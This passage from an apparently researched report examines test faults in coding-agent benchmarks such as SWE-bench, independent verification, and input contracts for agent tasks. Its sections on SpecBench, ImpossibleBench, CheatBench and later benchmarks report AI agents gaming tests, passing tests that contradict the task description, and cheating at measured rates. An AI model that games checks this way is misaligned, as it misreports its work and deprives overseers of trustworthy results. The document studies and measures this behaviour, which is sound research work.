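The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers identified these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both totals treat every task that passed the filter as sound, so they leave out any faults the filter missed.

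In February, OpenAI had used the term "wide tests" for what it now called underspecified prompts. Both terms refer to the same mismatch between a task's tests and its description, but the new one treats the description as the part at fault. In the SymPy task, for example, someone could delete the tests for the two issues missing from the description or add those issues to it. The right fix depends on what the task's author wanted an agent to do.

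### Would every correct fix pass?

Expert audits are too expensive to repeat for every new benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tested whether language models could find overspecified tests, which demand details that the specification leaves open. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to imagine competent developers who know the repository and have read the specification, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The models had to judge whether, if each developer wrote a correct fix, all the fixes would pass the evaluation tests.

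The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4. The examples below come from their instructions.

| Score | Meaning | Problem in the issue | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind | The queue is empty after clearing |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3 | 2.5 rounds to 3, and −2.5 to −3 |
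| 3 | The tests accept only one of several valid results | An unknown file format should cause a clear error | The error message has one exact wording |
| 4 | The tests check how the fix works internally | Saving a user whose name contains an emoji crashes | A private function replaces the emoji with "?" |

Scores of 1 and 2 mean that every reasonable fix would pass, and scores of 3 and 4 mean that at least one reasonable fix would fail. It can be hard to decide which applies. In the rounding example, a developer who always rounds halves upwards would turn 2.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −2. This fits the issue but fails the test, so a score of 3 would also be defensible.

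A clearer case is the Django task `django-16667`, which concerns a form field where users select a year, month and day. If a request contains an extremely large number for one of these, the program crashes. The issue requires a fix for the crash but doesn't specify what the field should return instead.

One developer might fix the crash by returning the text "0-0-0", while another might return the submitted values unchanged, as the field already does for other invalid dates. Both fixes stop the crash, but the second fails the test, which requires exactly "0-0-0". If other parts of Django depend on that value, the issue is incomplete and should state the requirement. Otherwise, the test is too specific and should check only that the field handles the input without crashing.

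Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it at least a 3. They measured the error rate on tasks whose status was already known. Earlier human audits had identified the overspecified ones. A task counted as fine if all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had approved it and at least 90% of the 30 best submissions had solved it, with patches that differed from one another. After developing the instructions on some of these tasks, Aggarwal and Hu tested the models on 206 others. The models flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 supposedly fine ones (4%).

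Even those four may not be mistakes. In each, both models named a specific choice that the test requires but the specification leaves open, such as how to order a list after removing duplicates. Nearly every agent happened to make the required choice.

The models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). If the error rates from the 206 tasks applied to all of Verified, the true share would also be about 23%, because the missed tasks and false flags would nearly cancel. But the known cases were clear, and the models may do worse on borderline tasks. No Pro tasks were known to be fine, so the rate of false flags there is unknown.

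On average, the 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks are also harder by other measures, but this doesn't explain the gap. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

The model calls used to judge all 1,343 tasks cost $94, or about seven cents per task. A human review costs about $100 but covers more kinds of fault.

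### Regrading the failed patches

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failing patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu ran them against looser tests. From the 30 best submissions, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed evaluation tests on flagged tasks but passed all the regression tests. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests only where they required something the specification left open. Each revised set of tests had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the original fix and patches that had passed before.

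The model produced valid revisions for 93 of the 108 tasks and left the other 15 unchanged. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the revised tests.

In some cases, the original test contradicted the issue. One issue asks Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to store its data according to a standard that puts such files in `~/.local/share/`, but the original test requires the folder for cached files. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the revised one.

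Loosening any test lets more patches through, whether or not the test was unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control. They took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and made Claude loosen one requirement in each. Of 417 patches that had failed, 120 (29%) then passed, 96 of them from five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so those patches probably should have failed.

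The difference between 61% and 29%, which is 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 50), is the better measure of unfair rejection. When Claude was free to decline and didn't see the earlier judgments, it loosened 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and left all 79 control tasks unchanged. This is limited evidence that the flags were correct, because Claude was also one of the two judges and may have reached the same opinion twice.

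Some revisions were also too loose. The new Pylint test would accept a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

The opposite error, accepting wrong patches, inflates scores. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified in two stages. They first used a language model to write tests for code that the patch affects but the original tests never run. Then they had a model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The second stage is a form of mutation testing that uses more realistic mistakes than a changed symbol.

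Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the top submission's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

The main example concerns how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the original fix converts it first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a number as the password.

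The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The new test reveals a real bug only if Django users write such passwords in their settings. Otherwise, it penalises patches over an input that never occurs. Stronger tests can also copy incidental details of the original fix. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS researchers checked all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found such tests in 53 of them, and revised or removed those tests. The 19.78% figure comes from the revised tests, but it still depends on judgments about what each issue implies.

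The two kinds of error can be compared for one submission, the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, since both studies regraded it:

| Tests | Tasks solved out of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 394 | 78.8% |
| Strengthened by Yu and colleagues | 311 | 62.2% |
| Loosened by Aggarwal and Hu | 439 | 87.8% |

The agent's patches are the same in every row. Adding both corrections to the original score would give 71.2%, but some patches that pass the looser tests might fail the stronger ones.

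*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to catch wrong patches without penalising unusual correct ones. For each patch that had passed a benchmark, an AI agent looked for requirements in the prompt that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the tested behaviour. Across five benchmarks, the method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches, or 34.4%. Language models decided what the prompts required, but every rejection comes with a test that other people can run.

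On SWE-bench Verified, the method rejected only 7.6% of passing patches. Part of the difference from SWE-ABS may be because the method follows the prompt more closely, but Yao and colleagues also used patches from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

On Pro, the rate was 29.2%. One task requires changing Navidrome, a music server, to record each album's image files in a new database column. The only graded test checks whether a folder scan finds the file `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch finds the file but never creates the column, and it passed. The repository already contained tests that fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

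### Descriptions written for the purpose

The faults in SWE-bench could all come from reusing old issues and tests. DeepSWE is a newer benchmark whose developers instead wrote 113 tasks from scratch, with tests meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour.

Yao and colleagues classified 29 of the 113 prompts (26%) as underspecified because they had at least one ambiguous requirement. They counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt never stated it and more than half of the models that had solved the task ignored it.

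One of these tasks concerns a log display that can scroll automatically as new lines arrive. The prompt asks for a flag named `is_following_end` but doesn't define it, which would have taken one sentence. When automatic scrolling is off and the log is empty, the flag could be true because the display is at the end of the log, or false because the display won't follow new lines. The reference solution makes it false, but all 30 passing patches that Yao and colleagues audited make it true.

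"Underspecified" means something different here than in OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's category covers requirements that the hidden tests enforce, so correct patches fail. In DeepSWE, the official tests don't check the ambiguous behaviour, so patches pass with either value of the flag. This doesn't affect the benchmark scores, but someone using the code could still get the wrong behaviour.

The 26% figure is also uncertain because the rule uses models as stand-ins for human readers. Yao and colleagues point out that models may infer an unstated requirement but skip it anyway, for instance because their instructions favour small changes. Models may also misread, in the same way, a prompt that people would find clear. Conversely, the rule misses ambiguities where most models happen to guess what the prompt's author wanted.

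### What carries over to ordinary development

The percentages from Verified and Pro should not be applied to ordinary projects, because the benchmarks' tests were written to confirm one fix, not to represent criteria that a customer and a developer had agreed on. A test that imported `get_annotation` was harmless in the original pull request, which also created the function, but became unfair when the benchmark used it to judge other solutions.

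The agents also couldn't see the evaluation tests or ask the person who had written the issue. On an ordinary team, a developer whose patch fails because of a missing function name can read the error message and fix the problem in a minute, or ask whether the name matters. False rejections are therefore likely to do less harm in practice than in a benchmark. The same isn't true of false acceptances, because a passing test gives nobody a reason to look further.

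The cause of these errors does carry over to other software projects. Anyone who bases tests on a finished program, including a coding agent testing its own work, may turn the program's incidental choices into requirements. A team can look for such tests by applying Aggarwal and Hu's question to its own test suite and asking the person who requested the software about any detail the criteria don't settle.

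Human review did not prevent mismatches in either Verified or Pro, even though the reviewers were looking for them. DeepSWE is closer to the work of a team that writes its descriptions and tests deliberately, but the log display example shows that a careful author can still leave out a definition. The writers knew what they meant by the flag, and their tests covered only cases where both readings of it give the same answer.

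## Whether an independent tester or reviewer closes the gap

The traditional remedy for blind spots like those of DeepSWE's developers is to have someone else do the testing. How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the builder's own tests.

### Misreadings, untested behaviour and targets

Sion and April describe three ways in which an agent can pass its own tests without having shown that its code is right:

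- Shared misreading: the agent misunderstands the specification, and its code and tests agree because both follow the misunderstanding.
- Untested behaviour: the agent writes correct code but tests only the cases it thought of. A later change could break one of the other cases and still pass.
- Tests as a target: the agent keeps changing the code until the tests pass, and far more programs pass the tests than meet the specification.

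An independent tester is good at finding untested behaviour. The tester only has to think of cases the builder didn't test, which doesn't require knowing more than the builder. If the charity's program handles blank rows correctly but has no test for them, a tester who tries a blank row covers that case.

When an agent is aiming to pass the tests, hiding them matters more than having a tester with fresh ideas, because the agent can't tailor its code to tests it can't see. Sion and April's verifier therefore shows the builder only counterexamples (the input, what the program did and which guarantee it broke), not the test code.

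An independent tester or reviewer will probably notice if the builder overlooked a stated requirement, such as ignoring the difference between upper and lower case. But if the criteria don't say whether case matters, the second person has to guess too, and may guess the same way as the builder.

### Correlated errors

The value of a second reader depends on how often both go wrong together. Suppose a point has two possible readings, and the builder and the tester each pick the wrong one with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

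p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.1, this is 0.01 if the errors are independent and 0.055 if ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 1, it is 0.1, the same as with no tester.

People make correlated errors too. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together. Zietsman (2026) argues that the problem is worse when a model reviews another from the same family, because the two share training data, among other things. Zietsman also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that errors in model-written tests were tightly clustered, while human programmers' errors were spread widely.

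Voting among models has the same weakness. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, whom Zietsman also cites, found that models often produce the same plausible but wrong program, so a vote discards the few correct programs.

### An experiment with 46 seeded faults

Sion and April use their verifier to address only two of the four gaps they describe. The verifier's evidence addresses the conformance gap between the specification and the program, and hiding its tests addresses the evaluation gap between the specification and the visible tests. They leave the requirement gap to a person, who approves a Verification Contract listing what has to be demonstrated before release. They leave the model gap to evidence from production.

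They then tested the verifier on three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each had a specification with ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests of normal use, and a larger set of hidden tests. Sion and April wrote the first service themselves. Two models that took no other part in the experiment, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the other two.

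The three services had 14, 17 and 15 seeded faults. Each fault was a single local edit that made the reference program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers then wrote tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. In the table, a false oracle is a test that rejects the reference program.

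| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Seeded faults detected | False oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| The same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| The same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| The same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
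| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Sion and April registered two comparisons in advance. In the first, the same-model verifier that read the specification and then the code did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on 1, with 34 ties (p = 0.006). Seven of the 11 faults were in the booking service and four were in the documents service. On the loans service, the verifier and the builder found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

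The faults that accounted for the difference were mostly in interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. In the payment service, for instance, a key that prevents duplicate payments must be tied to the user. One seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in the same service, while the verifier caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

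The second comparison was between verifiers from different providers. GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none, with 33 ties. With only one pair of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of a different provider from the effect of a less capable tester. But it does show that switching to a tester from another company doesn't guarantee an improvement.

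All 15 of the builder's programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Untested behaviour was therefore the only one of the three failures that occurred in the experiment, and the seeded faults are best understood as mistakes that somebody might introduce later. The experiment doesn't show whether a fresh tester would catch a misreading, because the builder didn't misread anything that the hidden tests covered.

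The conditions made misreadings unlikely. After a first pilot, Sion and April had rewritten the documents service's specification to state four subtle interactions precisely, and the hidden tests for all three services were meant to cover only what their specifications settled. However, two of the same-model verifiers asked about points that the documents specification left open, but the builder never did.

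### Correct programs that the verifier blocked

If a team released only programs that passed every test the verifier wrote, the most successful verifier in the experiment would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs.

Most of these blocks came from a defect in the harness, the software that ran the tests. The harness called every test function without arguments, so tests in a common format that needs arguments crashed on every program, including the reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had looked invalid. The detection scores left these tests out, so the defect probably made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were. When Sion and April ran the tests properly, the main comparison changed from 11–1 to 11–0.

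Even then, the verifier would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, although only 0.7% of its tests were false oracles. A small error rate adds up over a large suite. If a suite had 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, about half of all correct programs would fail at least one:

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

The rate of false oracles is only loosely related to how much a tester blocks. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, yet it blocked nothing once the harness worked. Most false oracles in the experiment required behaviour that the specification left open, and a builder's program may pass such a test even though the reference fails it.

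Some of the independent tester's tests had the opposite problem and blocked a correct program in two runs. They required the service to accept passwords containing characters that the computer can't encode. The specification doesn't mention such passwords, but the tests counted as valid because the reference happens to accept them. Auditors found the same overspecification in SWE-bench.

The builder could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. In one run it correctly explained that the failures came from how the harness called the tests, and left its code unchanged. No correct program became incorrect in any run. Sion and April therefore recommend showing a person which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of only a verdict. They could not measure how many faulty programs such a gate would stop, because none of the programs were faulty.

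### Reviewers who don't know the rule

Zietsman ran three experiments on AI reviewers that saw only the code. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and every reviewer examined each function five times. For comparison, Zietsman also ran Given/When/Then scenarios that targeted the planted bugs, and these scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments.

The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as an error in the leap-year rule. Claude found all of them every time, which didn't support Zietsman's hypothesis that a reviewer shares the coder's blind spots.

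The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, where the code used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five runs, it instead questioned whether the input was sorted and declared the code correct.

For the third experiment, Zietsman used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q.

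| Subject of the rule | Reviews that found the bug, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 20 |
| The start of the gas industry's day | 17 |
| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 15 |
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 5 |
| Order of diagnoses in medical coding | 0 |

Under the medical rule, a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the principal diagnosis. None of the four reviewers came close to identifying this rule. In the fuel example, the program swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed the swap every time, but Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones.

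These experiments are small, and the bugs were chosen to test the hypothesis, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary code. Two of the four reviewers also ran on Anthropic models. Small clues affected the results, as when Amazon Q's score on the gas rule fell from 5 out of 5 to 2 out of 5 after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer.

The comparison with the scenarios is also uneven, because each scenario contained the relevant rule and its author already knew where the bug was, while the reviewers had no specification. The results therefore show the value of having the rule more than any advantage of tests over reviewers. Zietsman had to discard a first run of the second experiment because comments in the code stated the conventions, and Claude could check the code against them.

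The medical rule is in published guidelines, so a newer model may well have learned it. Zietsman considers rules known only inside one organisation the most serious case, but a public experiment can't test such rules because it would have to reveal them.

A written specification gives the reviewer the missing rule but doesn't guarantee a good review. Zietsman cites two papers by Jin and Chen in which models judged code against requirements written in prose. The models often rejected correct code, and prompting them for more reasoning made this worse.

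### Agents that satisfy the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent works towards tests it can see. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features in ways the specification already requires. The paper measures the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, which is close to Sion and April's evaluation gap.

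The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Their own inspection suggests that the term is too strong for most of the gap, because deliberate exploits were rare and the usual problem was that features worked separately but not together. Many human programmers have delivered software with the same problem without trying to game a test.

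Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on a compiler task. Hidden tests at least reveal such failures. Sion and April found no gap on their three services, perhaps because the services were small and their builder was newer than the models in SpecBench.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. Agents were told to follow the description, so any pass meant the agent had departed from it. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of a comparable set of short exercises.

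Instructions made a large difference. On another set of short exercises, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 92% to 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. AI reviewers were unreliable. Two Claude models recognised 86–89% of the violations on short exercises but only 42–65% on the larger tasks.

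These rates should be treated with some caution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded about one in six of the altered SWE-bench tasks because the changed test files were broken. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that contradictory tests can also lead an agent to repair a test and openly report doing so, which is not really cheating.

Newer models differ a great deal. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted violations among apparent passes on SWE-Bench Pro:

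| Model | Violations | Successor | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) |

Good behaviour on coding tasks may not extend to other work. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, and overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate was 0% in software engineering, where cheating meant looking for an existing fix, but 47% overall.

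Cheating also doesn't necessarily distort results much. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), fourteen models made 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks. Scoring intentional cheating as zero changed only eight scores, partly because the other cheating attempts had already scored zero.

### Errors in the specification itself

The office manager's criterion, "Keep the entry in the last row", is wrong because the file's newest entries are at the top. Independent testing does little to catch this mistake. A fresh tester who reads the criterion carefully will require the last row, and so will hidden tests and a tester from another provider.

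Zietsman puts such errors in a separate category that no verification pipeline can catch, and recommends user testing and observing how people use the software. Wang's (2026) paper on hardware design, *Between Spark and Silicon*, divides independence into four mechanisms: separate authority to accept the work, independently written requirements, different methods of verification, and protected hidden tests. Of these, independently written requirements have the best chance of exposing the office manager's mistake. If the newsletter's editor separately wrote "Keep the newest entry", the two criteria would conflict on the charity's file, and someone would have to find out why.

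An agent might also notice the mistake by opening the file and seeing from the sign-up dates that the last row is the oldest. But that requires access to the file, and a builder with the same access could notice it just as well as an independent tester.

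## Input contracts for coding tasks

An independent tester inherits whatever is wrong with the criteria, so a team that wants to fix them has to do it before the builder starts. An input contract is a rule for this. It has three parts:

1. a list of fields that every task description must contain
2. the conditions that the content of each field must meet
3. a gate, which is the procedure that decides whether work may start and what happens if it may not

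Koch (2026), in *Agentic Agile-V*, a proposed process for working with coding agents, calls the filled-in form for one task a brief.

### Preconditions, templates and Verification Contracts

In Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract", which Alenezi counts among the ancestors of specification-driven development, a precondition is a condition that the caller of a function must meet. The Dafny function `Max` requires a non-empty list (`|nums| > 0`), so a caller who passes an empty one is at fault. An input contract puts a similar obligation on the person who files a ticket. But while a computer can evaluate `|nums| > 0` exactly, somebody has to judge whether a ticket covers the edge cases that matter.

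Many agile teams have a Definition of Ready, a list of conditions that a user story must meet before the team starts work on it. The list often includes the INVEST qualities. If the team never starts a story that fails these conditions, the list serves as an input contract. The list can be fairly loose if developers still discuss the details with the customer, but an agent that skips this discussion needs more of those details in writing.

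A prompt template provides fields but does not require anyone to fill them in. GitHub recommends issue templates with fields such as "description" and "acceptance criteria" for its coding agent, Copilot, to make issues easier to write and more consistent. If someone leaves a field empty and nobody objects, the agent starts anyway.

Sion and April propose a Verification Contract, which is also written before any code but governs release. For each requirement, it lists guarantees (claims that a test could refute) and the techniques and thresholds that would count as evidence for them. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the size of the program, so a person can still review it when there is too much code to read.

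Their illustration is a service where users may read only the documents they own. One guarantee is that, for any two different users A and B, no request by A returns a document owned by B. The required evidence includes tests over sequences of requests, and these tests must catch every permission check that has been deliberately broken. The illustration also lists as an open question whether an administrator may read all documents, yet the accompanying sample report counts the requirement as verified. An administrator is presumably a user too, so the guarantee, read literally, would bar administrators from reading other users' documents, even though nobody decided that. Under an input contract, somebody would have to answer the question or record an assumption before the agent built the permission checks.

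### Eight fields

| Field | What it states | Defect it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Why the person wants the change | Error, because a reader may notice that a criterion doesn't serve the goal |
| Observable outcomes | Results that someone can see or measure | Vagueness, ambiguity, unobservability |
| Edge cases | Unusual inputs and what should happen to them | Incompleteness |
| Interface names | Functions, files and options that the tests will use | Incompleteness, when the tests depend on a name that the builder can't guess |
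| Constraints and permissions | What the agent may not change or do | Incompleteness, when a program gives the right output but does damage elsewhere |
| Assumptions | Facts about the data and the surroundings | Error, because someone can check the fact |
| Points left open on purpose | Choices that the builder may make | Excess detail in the tests |
| Checks | How the team will verify each criterion | Vagueness, unobservability |

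None of these fields prevents contradiction. Two good entries can conflict with each other, so the gate has to compare them.

Interface names matter most when somebody other than the builder writes the tests. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents build whole projects from an empty folder. It gives the agent an Interface Contract along with the description. The contract fixes the names, the arguments, and the types of results and errors, but leaves the internal design to the agent. In one task, the agent writes a parser for TOML, a format for settings files. The parser's function `loads` must have an option called `parse_float`, which lets the caller choose how to convert decimal numbers. The tests use this option to request Python's exact `Decimal` type and check that 0.1 comes through without rounding. If the description left out the option's name, a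 correct parser could fail, as patches without `get_annotation` did in SWE-bench Verified.

Constraints guard against damage that output tests rarely detect. Koch's examples include no changes to unrelated files, no new dependencies without a justification, and no broad restructuring during a bug fix. Because they limit how the agent works, constraints can become too detailed. Giving a reason for each one helps a reader tell a real constraint from a habit.

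The field for open points lists what a tester should not test. In *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of large changes to the software that trains and runs AI models, every behaviour in a task prompt is either a requirement or a decision explicitly left to the agent.

A longer brief isn't necessarily better, since unnecessary or mismatched instructions can make agents less successful. Koch therefore aims to include only information that bears on a decision.

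### The gate

A proposed brief goes through five steps:

1. Check that every field has content. A program can do this, and it can reject leftover placeholder text too. "None" is an acceptable entry for edge cases, but the requester has to write it.
2. Check that somebody could test each criterion. The requester or a tester gives one result that would meet the criterion and one that would not. A program can confirm that both examples are there, but a person has to judge whether they fit the criterion.
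3. Look for contradictions, meaning an input for which two criteria demand different results. A language model can suggest candidates, and for formal criteria a program can sometimes prove that there are none. The requester decides which criterion gives way.
4. List the open points. A program can collect the ones that somebody has marked, and a model can suggest others. Only the requester can tell which of them matter.
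5. Reject the brief, ask, or proceed. Rejection makes sense if there is no usable goal or criterion to build on. Asking makes sense if different answers would lead to results that the requester would care about. If a wrong guess would be cheap to undo, the agent can proceed and record its assumption.

The last step depends on the risk, so Koch includes a risk class in the brief. A team can accept a throwaway prototype after little more than a trial run, while a change to a database needs regression tests, a rollback plan, and a reviewer's approval. Koch uses these classes to decide when to accept finished work, but they are just as useful at the start for deciding whether a guess is tolerable.

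InfraDev automatically checks prompts for missing interface names. A program collects every name that the original solution introduces and the tests use, and a linter (a tool that checks text against fixed rules) rejects any prompt that omits one. This works because the solution and the tests already exist. On an ordinary project, a team that writes its tests first can still compare the names the tests import with those in the brief.

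*CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026), a benchmark for building features in the Unreal game engine, includes a useful check for the second step. A reference solution must pass all the checks for a task, and the unchanged project must fail. An ordinary team has no reference solution, but it can run its new tests on the existing code. If a test for new behaviour already passes, it isn't testing that behaviour.

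Language models can help with the steps that need more than a search for missing text. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) presents 32 criteria based on GitHub's advice and personal experience, including the absence of ambiguity and contradiction, coverage of edge cases, and clear assumptions. GPT-5-mini scored issues from 0 to 5 on each criterion in three separate runs. The runs agreed strongly on 23 criteria, moderately on 6 and poorly on 3. When they disagreed, two runs gave the same score and the third differed by one point. In a manual check of whether issues were of high or low quality, the model's precision was 88.75%.

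A one-point difference can change a gate's decision. Sayagh put the cutoff for high quality between 3 and 4, so an issue near it could pass on one run and fail on the next. Majority voting reduces this problem, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. A high score for edge cases means only that the issue appears to cover them.

In Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for defining software before building it, the model that drafts the specification puts `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` next to a requirement it considers unclear. A checklist that SkillsMP reproduces includes checks that none of these markers remain and that the requirements are "testable and unambiguous". A text search can verify the first, but the second requires judgement, and the model that wrote the specification does the judging. As the results on Verus-SpecGym suggest, its approval of its own work is weak evidence.

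Spec Kit also limits the model to three markers for unresolved points, and the model is supposed to make informed guesses where a reasonable default exists. The mailing-list ticket has five open points, so the model would have to guess at least two. That may be a sensible compromise, since people stop reading long lists of questions, but the guesses should then appear as assumptions that the office manager can see.

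### Comparing existing forms

Few published forms are complete input contracts. Some supply fields and others supply a gate. *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2009) provides sentence patterns that improve individual entries, but it supplies neither fields nor a gate.

| Form | What a task needs | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's guidance for Copilot | A clear description, complete acceptance criteria, directions to the relevant files | The agent can start anyway |
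| Spec Kit | Sections of a template, with no open markers | A checklist item fails, and the model or the user edits the text |
| EARS | Requirements that fit one of five sentence patterns | The writer rewords the requirement |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Written requirements and, where relevant, the names that the tests expect | The benchmark's developers add them before an agent sees the task |
| CraftBench-UE | An outcome that meets three admission criteria | The lead author filters out the proposal |
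| Agentic Agile-V | A reviewed brief | The agent should not start to implement |

GitHub's guidance comes closest to a gate in its list of tasks that people may prefer to do themselves, which includes those that have ambiguous requirements, need deep domain knowledge, or involve personally identifiable information. The charity's small job would fall into the last category, because a mailing list consists of names and addresses. But the list is only advice to the person who assigns the task, and Copilot doesn't reject issues that lack acceptance criteria.

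The full version of Spec Kit's template used in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) has eight sections: a header, a user story, acceptance scenarios in Given/When/Then form, edge cases, functional requirements, key entities, success criteria and assumptions. Some of these overlap. In one specification, a functional requirement is that a Python library must preserve the data type of each coordinate when it combines several dimensions, and the matching success criterion is that a coordinate created with the type `i4` still has that type afterwards. The overlap makes the text longer, but it also gives a reader a chance to notice if the two versions of a requirement disagree.

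Copies of the template differ. The one on the documentation site Mintlify has no sections for edge cases or assumptions, so a team should check its own copy. Spec Kit's checklist also rules out implementation details such as languages, frameworks and APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. This guards against excess detail, but it also removes the names that a separate tester needs. The toolkit leaves these names for the later planning phase, which has a folder for interface contracts, so a tester who reads only the specification won't find them.

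Mavin and colleagues were engineers at Rolls-Royce who rewrote a section of the certification rules for aircraft engines. They wanted to remove eight problems, among them ambiguity, vagueness, omission and untestability. Their patterns can be applied to the mailing list as follows:

| Type of requirement | Keyword | Mailing-list example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | None | The clean-up shall leave the old file unchanged. |
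| Triggered by an event | When | When it finishes, the clean-up shall report the number of rows it removed. |
| Active in a certain state | While | While a newsletter is going out, the clean-up shall not run. |
| Response to unwanted behaviour | If, then | If a row has no address, then the clean-up shall keep the row. |
| For an optional feature | Where | Where the list has a status column, the clean-up shall respect opt-outs. |

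The "if, then" pattern is probably the most useful for acceptance criteria. In the engineers' experience, early requirements often omit failures and other unwanted events, and having a pattern specifically for these events makes the omissions easier to notice. Rewriting the text removed five of the eight problems. However, the engineers had developed the patterns on that same text, so the result is weak evidence of how well the patterns work elsewhere.

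A sentence can also fit a pattern and still be defective. One of the rewritten requirements is that the engine control system "shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations", but "unacceptable" has no threshold unless another document defines one. Similarly, "the clean-up shall respect opt-outs" in the table doesn't specify how to treat someone who opted out and later signed up again. The method also doesn't address conflicting requirements, which Mavin and colleagues left out partly because their source text contained none.

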